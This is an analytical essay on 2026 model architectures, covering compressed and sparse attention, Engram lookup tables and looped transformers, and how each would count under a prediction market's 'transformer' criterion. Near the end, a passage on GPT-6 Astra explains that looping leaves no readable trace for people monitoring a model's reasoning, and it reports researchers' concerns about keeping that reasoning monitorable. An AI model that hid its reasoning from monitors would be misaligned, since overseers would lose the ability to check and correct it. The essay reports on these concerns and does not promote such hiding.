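DeepSeek's next generation of models reduces both costs by merging the cached entries of neighbouring tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that accept up to a million tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Both alternate between two kinds of attention layer.

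The first kind, Compressed Sparse Attention, merges every m tokens into one entry, and the indexer selects from the merged entries. If m is 4, a million tokens become 250,000 entries, and the indexer computes a quarter as many scores. The second kind, Heavily Compressed Attention, merges far more tokens into each entry and then reads all the entries without selecting. V4-Flash has 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 layers that merge every 128 tokens into one entry, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). In those 20 layers, a million tokens become about 7,800 entries.

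Each merged entry is a weighted average,

Cᵢ = Σⱼ Sⱼ ⊙ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the original entry of token j and Sⱼ is a list of weights, one for each number in the entry. The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied number by number. The model computes the weights from the tokens themselves, and a softmax makes them add up to one across the merged tokens, so a name can count for more than a comma. In the first kind of layer, neighbouring groups overlap, and each entry draws on 2m tokens.

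An average can't preserve every token exactly, so both kinds of layer also read the most recent tokens uncompressed. The compressed cache keeps growing with the text, unlike the memory of a linear layer, so the proof that a fixed-size memory must eventually lose information doesn't apply to it. In both kinds of layer, computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text, but with a much smaller constant.

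At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% as much computation as V3.2 and 7% as much cache.

These savings weaken one of the main arguments for linear layers. DeepSeek-V3 needed 70 KB of cache per token. If V3.2 needs about the same, V4-Pro's cache is roughly 7 GB at a million tokens, compared with 29 GB for K3. So a model can use softmax attention in every layer and still need less cache than a hybrid with three quarters linear layers.

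DeepSeek placed V4-Pro about three to six months behind the leading models. On reasoning tests, it scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with texts of up to a million tokens. V4 also differs from V3.2 in its training method and in the connections between its layers, so these scores don't show how compression alone affects quality.

### SubQ's claim

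The Miami company Subquadratic says it has eliminated the remaining quadratic step. *Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026), published on 5 May by a co-founder, presents the company's model as the first LLM with a fully subquadratic architecture and as a "ground-up redesign of how attention works". It also announces $29 million in seed funding and a research result at 12 million tokens.

Attention-free models such as Falcon Mamba avoided quadratic computation before SubQ. The more interesting claim is that SubQ does so with the quality of a leading model. At launch, SubQ scored 95.6% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 94.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On MRCR v2, which asks for several pieces of information from a long text, Subquadratic reported a score of 83 for a research version, but the production version scored 65.9, below GPT-5.5's 74.

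Six weeks later, Ramirez and colleagues disclosed that they had built the next version, SubQ 1.1 Small, from an existing open-weight model rather than training it from scratch. They replaced the model's attention with Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA) and extended its maximum context length in stages from 262,000 to 2 million tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) reports roughly a trillion tokens of additional pre-training. Alex Whedon, another co-founder, said the company started from open weights because of its funding and stage of development, according to Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère*. A former OpenAI researcher quoted by Verdict had thought SubQ was almost surely an open model adapted to sparse attention.

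SubQ therefore resembles DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also converted from a finished model with about a trillion tokens of further training. Both SSA and DeepSeek's indexer choose tokens by content, but Ramirez and colleagues say SSA differs in that the work of choosing grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Such a selector can't compare each token with every earlier one, so it has to rule out most of the text without scoring it token by token. Ramirez and colleagues don't explain how SSA does this.

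They report that at 12 million tokens, SSA reads 0.13% of the text for each token. This is about 16,000 tokens, nearly eight times as many as V3.2 reads. At a million tokens, one SSA layer takes 966 milliseconds on a GPU, while full attention with FlashAttention-2 takes 54,164, or 56 times as long. Below about 16,000 tokens, SSA has no speed advantage.

### Appen's tests and a newer model

Subquadratic hired the data company Appen to test its models. *Technical Benchmark Brief* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) reports that the small models found a single hidden fact in all 50 texts of a million tokens and all 50 of 2 million. At 6 and 12 million tokens, they found it in 49 out of 50. Appen attributes the 6 and 12 million token results to a "nano" variant, whereas Ramirez and colleagues list them under SubQ 1.1 Small. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the model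 solved 89.7% of 1,055 problems within four attempts.

Clubic reports that Appen tested the model only through its online interface, without access to the weights or training data. For the speed tests, Appen received the attention software's source code and confirmed the 56-fold speedup.

This is good evidence that SSA is fast and that SubQ can find a fact in a very long text, but weaker evidence that SSA matches full attention in quality, because finding one fact is among the easiest long-text tasks. SubQ 1.1 Small scored 99.1% on the broader RULER test, but only at 128,000 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, it scored 85.4%, against 92% for Claude Opus 4.8. In The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*, the independent researcher Will Depue said that Subquadratic may have built something useful, but that the public evidence did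 not show it had solved the quadratic bottleneck.

Subquadratic has since made a stronger model, SubQ Savant, generally available. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (Subquadratic, 2 December 2026) reports a score of 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, a much harder test than finding one fact. The company compares Savant with Anthropic's two smaller models.

| Test | SubQ Savant | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
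|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR, reasoning over long inputs | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 |
| DeepSWE, programming | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 |
| Fin-RATE, financial analysis | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 |

Savant does best on long inputs, as its design suggests, but trails Sonnet on the other three tests. It accepts 4 million tokens, a third of the 12 million that Subquadratic advertised in May. Whedon explained that customers first need time to get used to such long inputs (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*).

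Subquadratic also says that an SSA layer needs 575 times less computation than full attention at 4 million tokens. A comparison with V4 would be more informative, since V4 already avoids much of the computation that full attention requires.

### How these models would count

Under ThanhDo's rules, sparse variants count as transformers, so if M2, V3.2, V4 or SubQ were the leading system, its architecture would favor Yes. Success for sparse attention makes Yes more likely.

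V4 is the least obvious of these cases under the layer count because its layers read averages of tokens. But they still use softmax attention, so they count for the same reason as the windowed layers of gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek also reports that V4 retains the transformer architecture, even though the company, like Moonshot, changed how information passes between layers.

Subquadratic describes its work differently. Dangel told The Next Web that nobody will be building on transformers in a few years. If that happened because everyone adopted sparse attention like SubQ's, the market could still resolve Yes. The bigger risk to Yes is that Subquadratic might not disclose the parameter count of a leading SubQ model, which would trigger the rule on missing evidence.

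Sparse attention can also be combined with linear layers. According to Raschka, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 12 sparse attention layers and 36 linear ones, which use Gated DeltaNet. Its indexer selects blocks of four tokens instead of single tokens. Naive-N0.5-Flash, which Raschka also describes, uses local windows of 128 tokens instead of linear layers. It has 39 local-window layers and nine with DeepSeek's sparse attention.

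| Model | Token mixers | Whole-model count | Layer count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | Full attention | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sparse attention | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Compressed attention, partly sparse | 100% | 100% |
| SubQ 1.1 Small | Sparse attention | 100% | 100% if SSA uses a softmax |
| Naive-N0.5-Flash | Sparse and windowed attention | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Linear and sparse attention | 100% if classed as a transformer | about 25% |

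## DeepSeek Engram: parameters stored in lookup tables

Linear and sparse attention change how tokens exchange information, but attention holds only a small part of a large model's weights (1.3% in Kimi K3). Nearly all the rest are in the experts. DeepSeek's Engram method moves some weights from the experts into large lookup tables, and the model reads only a few rows per token. These tables can grow without adding computation, so the transformer could end up with a minority of the parameters while still doing almost all the computation.

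*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the method under the name Engram. The paper starts from the observation that transformers use up layers recognizing fixed phrases. In one model, the vector for the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented a part of the United Kingdom in the first two layers, a royal title in the fourth, and Diana herself only in the sixth. A table could supply the same information in one step.

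### From a phrase to a table row

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. At each position in the text, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three.

1. It merges variants of the same word. "Apple" and "apple" are different tokens, but Engram gives them one number. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. A hash function, which is a fixed rule of arithmetic, turns each n-gram into a row number. The remaining tokens can form almost 10 billion pairs and about a quadrillion triples, far too many for each to have its own row.
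3. The model reads one row from each of 16 tables, eight for pairs and eight for triples, and joins the rows into a single vector e.
4. A gate decides how much of this vector to let through.
5. The model adds the result to the token's current vector and continues with attention and experts as usual.

Because there are fewer rows than n-grams, different n-grams sometimes share a row. Engram reduces this problem by using several tables. Suppose the hash is the remainder after dividing an n-gram's number by the number of rows. N-grams 25 and 46 then both get row 4 in a table with 7 rows, but they get rows 3 and 2 in a table with 11. Two n-grams rarely share a row in every table, so the combination of rows usually tells them apart.

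The tables return the same vector for a phrase wherever it appears, even if the phrase means something else in this text. The gate corrects for that. It is a number between 0 and 1:

α = σ(RMSNorm(h)ᵀ RMSNorm(k) / √d)

Here h is the token's current vector, which already contains information from earlier in the text, and k is e multiplied by a trained matrix. RMSNorm rescales both vectors to a standard length, d is the number of entries in each, and σ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 3 gives a gate value of 0.95, and a score of −3 gives 0.05. In the trained model, the gate value tended to be high at the end of set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

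The gate uses queries, keys and values, as attention does, but it isn't softmax attention because it compares a token with one retrieved vector and not with other tokens. In a 12-layer test model, a single Engram module helped most at the second layer, because one round of attention had given the gate some context but the model had not yet used many layers to recognize phrases.

### Tables against experts

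For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 72 selectable experts per layer. They trained a second model with 55 and used the freed parameters for lookup tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30. Both models had the same number of active parameters and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had the same 55 experts and much larger tables.

| | Experts only | With tables | With larger tables |
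|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, in billions | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| Parameters in tables, in billions | 0 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA, factual questions | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH, reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval, programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH, mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

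The second model beat the first on all of these tests with no more parameters or computation. Surprisingly, it gained more in reasoning than in recalling facts. According to the paper, this is because the tables spare the early layers some work, which leaves more layers for everything else. In support of this, the vectors at layer 5 of the model with tables most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without them. Attention may also benefit, since it no longer has to piece phrases together. On a test of retrieving several items from a text of 32,000 tokens, the score rose from 84.2 to 97.0.

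The third model improved on most tests but not all. Cheng and colleagues think it had not trained for long enough, because its lead in loss was still growing when training ended.

DeepSeek also switched off the tables in a trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model had never trained without its tables, but much of its factual knowledge seems to be stored in them rather than in the transformer layers.

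### The best division

To find the best split of parameters between experts and tables, the team varied the number of experts and the size of the tables while keeping total parameters constant, at 5.7 billion in one set of models and 9.9 billion in another. About a tenth of the parameters were active. The loss was lowest when 20–25% of the inactive parameters were in tables, which is 18–23% of all parameters. At the larger size, the loss was 1.7248 without tables and 1.7109 with the best split.

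A quarter of the inactive parameters is less than a quarter of the whole model. A developer who follows this result would therefore keep more than 75% of the model's parameters in the transformer, even if the lookup tables don't count as part of it.

But the curve is fairly flat. Models with 60% of their inactive parameters in tables (54% of all their parameters) did about as well as models with only experts. Beyond that point, they had too few experts left, and lookups could not replace computation.

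A developer also doesn't need to hold the total number of parameters constant, because using a parameter in a table takes fewer resources than using one in an expert. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept a model of 3 billion parameters unchanged and attached larger and larger tables to it, with up to about 13 billion parameters in the tables. The loss fell at a steady rate as the tables grew. At the largest size, the tables held about 81% of all the parameters.

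### Keeping the tables in ordinary memory

Table parameters are cheap to store because they don't need a GPU's own memory, which is fast but scarce. Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the server can compute them in advance and fetch the rows from its ordinary memory while the GPU is busy with the first layer. A router, by contrast, chooses experts from the token's current vector, so the choice isn't known until the computation reaches the router's layer.

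Cheng and colleagues tested this with a table of 100 billion parameters.

| Model without experts | Tokens per second, no table | With the table | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 9,032 | 8,858 | 1.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | 6,316 | 6,140 | 2.8% |

In these two set-ups, the transformer held about 4% and 7% of the parameters. The test measured speed but not quality, and both models were small enough to avoid the heavy communication between GPUs that large mixtures of experts cause. The test does show that the computation required wouldn't stop a developer from building a system whose tables hold far more parameters than its transformer.

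At 16 bits per number, a table of this size takes up 200 GB of ordinary memory. TechRadar's *New AI method lets models think harder while avoiding costly bandwidth* reported that prices for such memory had risen fivefold in ten weeks.

### LongCat-Flash-Lite

The Chinese delivery company Meituan arrived at a similar design in the same month. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LongCat-Flash-Lite, an open-weight model with 68.5 billion parameters, of which 2.9 to 4.5 billion are active. Its tables cover runs of two, three and four tokens. Unlike Engram, it has no gate and uses the tables only at the input, where it averages the retrieved vectors with the token's ordinary vector.

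Anyone can calculate the size of these tables from the model's published settings. The code in vLLM, a program for running language models, shows how they fit together. Four tables for each of the three lengths make 12. Each has about 78 times as many rows as the vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, and each row has 3,072/12 = 256 numbers. The total is

12 × (78 × 131,072) × 256 ≈ 31.4 billion

or 46% of the model. The rest of the network holds 54%.

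Meituan also trained a version with extra experts in place of the tables. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the version with tables was ahead on 9 of 11 tests. It scored 5.1 points higher on BBH and 4.5 higher on DROP, a reading test, but 0.8 lower on MMLU. In an early attempt, the output of the first attention module was about ten times as large as the signal from the tables and drowned it out. Amplifying the table signal lowered the loss by 0.02.

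Liu and colleagues recommend adding tables only to models that already have many experts, and giving the tables no more than half of all parameters. Above that share, extra experts did better. DeepSeek similarly found that the advantage of tables disappears at about 54%. So in two different designs, tables stopped being the better use of a fixed number of parameters at around half, which is close to where the transformer would lose its majority.

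That limit may shift in larger models. With 280 million active parameters, the models with tables fell behind once total parameters exceeded 30 times the active ones, but with 1.3 billion they were still clearly ahead at 50 times. The larger models were wider but not deeper. The advantage shrank noticeably in models with more than 20 of Meituan's layers, each of which contains two attention parts. Information that enters only at the input probably fades on its way through a deep network, so Engram may lose less of its advantage because it can add information at later layers.

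### Use in larger models since January

The largest model known to use such tables is also from Meituan. *LongCat-2.0* lists 135 billion table parameters out of 1.6 trillion, or 8.4%. The model has 23 times as many parameters as LongCat-Flash-Lite but only about four times as many in tables, so the share has so far gone down with scale. According to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips*, the company keeps the share below 10% to preserve the advantage over a model with experts only.

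LongCat-2.0 is a strong model but not a leading one. It scored 70.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 73.8 for GPT-5.5 and 78.9 for Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, it scored 59.5, slightly above GPT-5.5 (58.6) but well below Opus 4.8 (69.2).

Many observers expected DeepSeek V4 to include Engram. PulseAugur reports that DeepSeek left it out, but this is weak evidence because the report is a machine-written summary of a Chinese article. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which followed in September, has 552 billion parameters. The Russian article *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash получила 552 млрд параметров и контекст до 1 млн токенов* (2026) describes the model's new way of reading prompts and its smaller cache, but doesn't mention lookup tables.

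MaxText, Google's open-source software for training language models, includes an Engram layer, which makes the method easy to try. This doesn't show whether Gemini uses Engram. No leading model is known to have large lookup tables, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about their best models to rule them out.

### How the tables would count

Engram's tables are weights in the ordinary sense, because training sets every number in them. Cheng and colleagues also distinguish such trained memories from systems that search an external store of text. ThanhDo's rules make the same distinction, counting trainable weights loaded into memory but not databases. The question could therefore resolve differently for two systems with equally large stores of knowledge if one kept its knowledge in trained tables and the other in a database.

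Some designs would fall between the two. A developer might fill the tables with vectors from another model and never train them further, which would make them more like a database. Cheng and colleagues also suggest keeping rarely used rows on solid-state drives, so most of the table would not be in memory at any given moment. But under the rules, every expert that could run on some input counts, so every row that the model could read should count too.

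It is harder to decide whether the tables are part of the transformer. Every transformer has a table of token vectors, which the whole-model count includes. LongCat-Flash-Lite's tables extend that table from single tokens to short phrases. Researchers also widely believe that feed-forward layers store facts much as a table does, so Engram arguably just moves some of that storage out of those layers. On this view, a network with Engram is a transformer with an unusually large vocabulary table, and 100% of its parameters count as transformer parameters.

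The tables could instead be treated as a separate neural module, because they take no part in attention or the feed-forward computation, and a developer could attach the same tables to a model made entirely of Mamba layers. N-gram models are also decades older than the transformer. Counting the tables separately gives the following shares.

| Model | Share in tables | Share left for the transformer |
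|---|---|---|
| Engram, 26.7 billion parameters | 21% | 79% |
| Engram, 39.5 billion parameters | 47% | 53% |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 46% | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 8% | 92% |

Two of these models would fail ThanhDo's 75% threshold, but all four would pass a simple majority. The layer count also requires deciding whether to include lookup tables. Leaving out the token tables made little difference for gpt-oss-120b, where they were 1% of the parameters, but leaving out the tables in LongCat-Flash-Lite would exclude the disputed parameters, which are 46% of the model.

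The whole-model count, which fits ThanhDo's text best, would include the tables. But the text is ambiguous, and whoever resolves the question might use a different count.

If the tables count separately, LongCat-2.0's would have to be much larger to change the answer. The rest of the model has about 1,465 billion parameters, so the transformer's share would fall below 75% if the tables grew from 135 billion parameters to more than 488 billion, and below 50% if they passed 1,465 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, tables of those sizes would take up about 1 TB and 2.9 TB of ordinary memory. Large servers can hold that much, so a developer could cross either threshold if larger tables kept improving the model.

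## GPT-6 Astra: a looped transformer whose details are secret

Anyone can check the shares calculated so far, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Meituan published the dimensions of their models. The strongest systems of December 2026 are proprietary, and the only public information about their design comes from a few sentences in official documents, press reports and remarks by employees.

### The leaders and what their developers disclose

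In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Individual benchmarks can show a clearer difference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost.

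Google's newest large model is Gemini 4 Argon. *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) reported that Google trained it for knowledge work, cybersecurity defence and creative writing. The blogger Zvi called it a substantial advance for Google in *Gemini 4 Argon*, but still preferred OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models.

OpenAI has become more secretive with each generation. In 2020, it published GPT-3's parameter count, number of layers and width. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 still described a "Transformer-style" model that predicts the next token, but did not give its size. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filtered datasets and reinforcement learning, but gives neither an architecture nor a parameter count.

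Google discloses slightly more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse mixture-of-experts "transformer-based model" and cites the 2017 transformer paper. It attributes part of the improvement over earlier Gemini models to changes in the architecture, but doesn't name them or give a parameter count. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) refers readers to the same card for the next version's architecture.

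It is less clear whether Google repeated that description for Gemini 4. Argon is the only Gemini 4 model listed on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, and its card was last updated on 13 October 2026. Zvi's short summary of the 14-page card covers the training data, chips, software and benchmarks, but not the architecture. Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is mostly about risks and safeguards.

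Google is much more open about the small models it gives away. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists sizes from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters and states which models use experts. The 12-billion-parameter model takes in raw pieces of images and sound without a separate encoder, the kind of extra module that made Gemma 3 awkward to classify under ThanhDo's rules.

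Anthropic published long safety reports on earlier Claude models without giving their parameter counts. If it did the same for Fable 5.2, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of that model's parameters belong to a transformer.

Gemini 3 Pro has the best official evidence for Yes of any closed model described here, because its label, "transformer-based", is close to ThanhDo's phrase "based primarily on transformers". But the label doesn't specify which token mixers the layers use, and NVIDIA's catalogue has a similar label for Kimi K3, even though that model is a hybrid.

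### Recurrent depth

GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses its layers differently from an ordinary transformer, which passes a token's vector through each layer once and gives every layer its own weights. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, sends the vector through some or all of the layers again before it produces a token. The weights are the same on every pass, so the model does more computation without having more parameters.

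Some calculations by hand work the same way, improving an answer by repeating one rule. To find the square root of 2, you can start with 1 and repeatedly average the current guess with 2 divided by that guess. The first three passes give 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, and the correct value is 1.41421.

If p layers run once and c layers run r times, the model stores p + c layers but does the computation of p + r·c layers. The table applies this to three models that Raschka describes.

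| Model | Layers stored | Passes through the shared layers | Layers computed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from ByteDance | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Geiping and colleagues' 3.5B model | 8 | 8 | 36 |
| The same model | 8 | 32 | 132 |
| The same model | 8 | 64 | 260 |

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, is the simplest case. It runs each token through its 22 layers twice. About a quarter of its 3 billion parameters are in the token tables, which leaves roughly 2.25 billion in the layers. If it had 44 separate layers instead, it would have about 5.25 billion parameters.

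Looping reduces the number of weights to store, but computing 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as computing 44 different layers once. The KV cache doesn't shrink either, because the vectors entering a layer differ between passes, and so do their keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried using one set of keys and values for both passes. This halved the cache but made the model worse, and they released the version with separate entries.

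Looping therefore doesn't reduce the memory demands that led Moonshot to linear attention and DeepSeek to compressed attention. A developer could combine looping with either method, so a looped model doesn't necessarily use softmax attention in every layer.

### The 2025 experiment and newer results

The Universal Transformer already looped a single layer in 2018, before most large language models existed, but it did poorly in the tests by Narang and colleagues. Interest revived after researchers found ways to loop whole groups of layers in larger models.

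In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model of 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Raschka explains the model's structure.

1. Two ordinary layers turn the input into a first set of vectors.
2. Four shared layers process these vectors again and again. At the start of each pass, the model joins the result of the previous pass with the output of the first two layers, and a trained matrix brings the combined vector back to the usual width.
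3. Two more ordinary layers turn the final result into a prediction.

Because the shared layers receive the original input on every pass, they don't have to preserve it. The team also drew the number of passes at random during training, so the model learned to work with different amounts of computation. Whoever runs it can then choose 8, 32 or 64 passes. The model can also stop early on a token if its predictions barely change from one pass to the next.

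Performance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, stopped improving after about eight passes, while performance on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval) kept improving with more. This fits the idea that looping helps when an answer requires several steps in a row.

*Beyond Parameters* (June 2025), which Raschka also summarizes, tested that idea more directly by measuring memory and reasoning separately. With the parameter count fixed, looping hardly changed how much information a model could store, but it improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems. A developer who wants a model to store more information therefore still has to add parameters, in experts or in lookup tables like Engram's.

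Other designs vary the number of passes from token to token. In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a small router sets how many times each token goes through the shared layers, so easy tokens can get fewer passes. The ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size tested, 135 million parameters. In larger models, the routed version matched it and often did better, especially with little training computation, but several designs were very close when given the most training computation.

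*SMELT* (September 2026) is the fairest recent comparison because it accounts for the extra computation in looped models, which can by itself make them look better. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. They use narrower vectors to offset the computation added by the second pass, and more experts to restore the total parameter count. Their attention heads are also adjusted to keep the KV cache about the same size. From tests on models with up to 54 billion parameters outside the token tables, *SMELT* estimates that looping reduces the training computation needed to reach the same loss by 6.8% to 18%.

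That gain is useful but modest. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, writes that studies have found savings of 50% to 90%. These figures are hard to apply to Astra without knowing what the studies held constant. A looped model with half the parameters of a larger one can match its performance without halving the computation, because each extra pass through the same layers takes as much computation as a pass through new ones.

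The number of useful passes is also uncertain. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved the model slightly, but slowed training and made it less stable. They also got better results by training the looped model from the start than by converting a finished transformer. A company that wants to loop its leading model may therefore have to decide before the main training run, whereas DeepSeek could add sparse attention afterwards.

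*Full-bandwidth transformer* (August 2026) feeds the final vector of one token into the computation for the next. In a base model with a billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on a mathematics test without reducing accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after instruction tuning. The design matters here because, unlike the loops in Nanbeige's and Geiping's models, it carries information forward in time, as an LSTM does.

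### What OpenAI confirmed about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth. The source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered on X within hours. He called the reporting confused and said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of steps that must run in sequence to produce a token. Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

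The statement allows very different models. GPT-4's depth is itself secret, but suppose it was 100 layers. Astra could then compute up to 200 layers per token, in any of these ways among others:

- 200 ordinary layers with no loop
- 100 layers that all run twice
- 40 layers that run once and 40 that run four times

These models would store 200, 100 and 80 layers. The statement also doesn't limit the width of the layers or the number of experts, which affect the parameter count far more. So it rules out dozens of passes through most of the network, but doesn't help estimate Astra's size.

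Kahn reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning readable. This is closer to a confirmation because it implies some looping, but Kahn paraphrases the researchers and quotes no one saying so outright. Pachocki also said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

About a week after the release, Raschka had still seen no official confirmation that Astra uses loops, but he thought it highly likely. He noted that Pachocki's figure would equally fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers, and he credited most of Astra's performance to better training methods and data. By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* treated recurrent depth in Astra as a fact.

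Astra's behaviour provides some indirect evidence about its design. The LessWrong post *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test of models answering without any written reasoning. At a 50% success rate, Astra could do tasks about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4. The post concludes that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to how much a model can work out without written reasoning.

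Looping could explain such a jump, but so could more parameters or better training. GPT-5.6 Sol was already well ahead of GPT-4 on the same test, and nobody has reported loops in that model. Astra probably loops some of its layers a small number of times, but OpenAI hasn't said which layers or whether they all use softmax attention. It is also not known whether GPT-6.2 Astra, the current leader, has the same design.

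Safety concerns could keep loops shallow, because the passes leave no readable text for people who monitor a model's reasoning. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October have urged AI companies not to pursue developments that make such monitoring harder.

### How a looped transformer counts

A looped transformer is still a transformer under every sensible count. Its layers have the usual attention and feed-forward parts, and running them twice doesn't change the weights. If all the layers use softmax attention, the whole-model count and the layer count are both 100%. Looping every layer doesn't change the component count, because attention's share of the stored weights stays the same.

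The word "recurrent" could cause confusion because Manifold's question about whether the first AGI will be a transformer excludes recurrence. That exclusion applies to the layers that move information between tokens. In a looped transformer, those layers still use attention, and the recurrence happens within the processing of a single token. The full-bandwidth design would be harder to judge because it also passes a vector from token to token, but it still has attention in every layer.

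ThanhDo counts trainable weights that the system loads into memory, so each weight counts once no matter how often it runs. This could matter for a looped hybrid. A model could have 25 softmax layers that each run four times and 75 linear layers of the same size that each run once. Softmax layers would then make up 100 of the 175 layers computed per token, or 57%, but only 25% of the weights. Someone could cite the 57% to argue that the model is "based primarily on transformers", although the layer count would give 25%.

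Loops could also lower the transformer's share in a model with large lookup tables. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters in its transformer layers and 135 billion in tables, the size of the tables in Meituan's LongCat-2.0. If the tables don't count as part of the transformer, its share is 82%. If the developer stores half as many layers and runs each twice, the layers hold 300 billion parameters and the share drops to 69%, below ThanhDo's threshold. The developer could instead use the saved memory for more experts, as in the SMELT experiments, and the share would stay at 82%.

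The report about Astra is therefore evidence for Yes only to the extent that "looped transformer" describes the whole network. A closed model could combine loops, linear layers and lookup tables, and nobody outside the company could tell.

### Applying the disclosure rules

If ThanhDo's market had to resolve today, with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader, the technology would probably support a Yes. But the rules on evidence could still lead to a No, or require the market to be judged on another model.

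The answer depends first on whether a closed leading model counts as "publicly known", which requires an open release or a credible leak. "Open release" could mean that anyone can use the model or that anyone can download it, and GPT-6.2 Astra is open only in the first sense. Benchmark results count as technical details under the rules, and outsiders can rerun many benchmarks through a paid interface, which favors treating a closed model as publicly known.

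If it does qualify, the missing parameter count makes the answer No. The report in The Information wouldn't supply the evidence, because it came from one anonymous source and the parts others have relayed describe the technique, not the size. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra, but prices can't replace a parameter count because they depend on hardware, profit margins and the number of active parameters. Kimi K3 activates less than 4% of its parameters for each token, so even an accurate estimate of a model's active parameters could be of little use for working out its total.

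A good argument against such a strict result is that the transformer's share of the parameters can be known even if the total isn't. If OpenAI stated that Astra consists of one transformer trained to predict the next token, with no other neural modules, the share would be 100% whether the model had one trillion parameters or ten. Nothing published about a leading model suggests that it has other modules large enough to push the share below 75%. Whoever resolves the market might accept this reasoning, although the resolution criteria call for the count itself.

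Even then, a short label may not be enough. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 3 Pro transformer-based in its model card, but doesn't say there that the model learned mainly by predicting the next token, which is the other half of ThanhDo's definition of an LLM. Most experts would assume it did, but the burden of proof is on Yes, and it's unclear from the rules whether a widely shared assumption meets it.

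If closed systems don't qualify as publicly known, the answer would probably depend on a member of the Kimi K3 family. That would solve the problem of missing evidence but bring back the dispute over hybrids.

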